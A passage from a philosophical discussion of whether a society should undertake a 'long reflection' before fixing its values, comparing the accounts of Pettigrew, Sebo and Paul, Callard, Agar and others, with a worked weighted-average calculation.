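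Those who treat transformative choices as ordinary decisions under uncertainty would have people assign probabilities to the unknown utilities of the outcomes. No society has completed a long reflection, so nobody can survey people who have been through one. The evidence fits a wide range of probabilities, and on Pettigrew's account people may act on any of them, so they could choose either to reflect first or not to. On Bykvist and Stefánsson's view, people could set the unknown experience aside if something known were important enough, such as a high risk of tyranny during the delay.

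Pettigrew's weighted average favours fixing today's values, which may be surprising in a theory that gives later selves a say. His formula counts only the selves who would exist if a given option were chosen. If a government fixes today's values, the people who would have reflected never exist, and both present and future people score the result at 100. If it waits, and present people have a weight of *w*, the score is

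50*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 40*w*,

which is never more than 90. Sebo and Paul describe a wider view that also counts the preferences people could have had if they had chosen differently. On that view, fixing today's values scores 100*w* + 60(1 − *w*), and waiting is better if *w* is below 0.375. With equal weights, fixing them still wins by 80 to 70. These sums put both groups' scores on one scale, though, and it would be even harder to justify this for two societies than for a woman before and after she has a child.

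Callard's account supports reflection that has some direction. A person who dimly sees that she has neglected the suffering of animals can aspire to understand it better, whereas a person who agrees to a thousand years of reflection with no aim in mind is only having an adventure. McQueen might add that someone who identifies as an open-minded inquirer has a reason to reflect, whatever comes of it. If the reasons for and against reflecting really were balanced, Chang would allow people to settle the matter by committing to one option.

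Agar would judge the whole process by what people care about now and reject any part that threatened to leave them radically changed. Blackford also starts from present values, but he would accept a series of moderate steps because he finds that many people already want to change.
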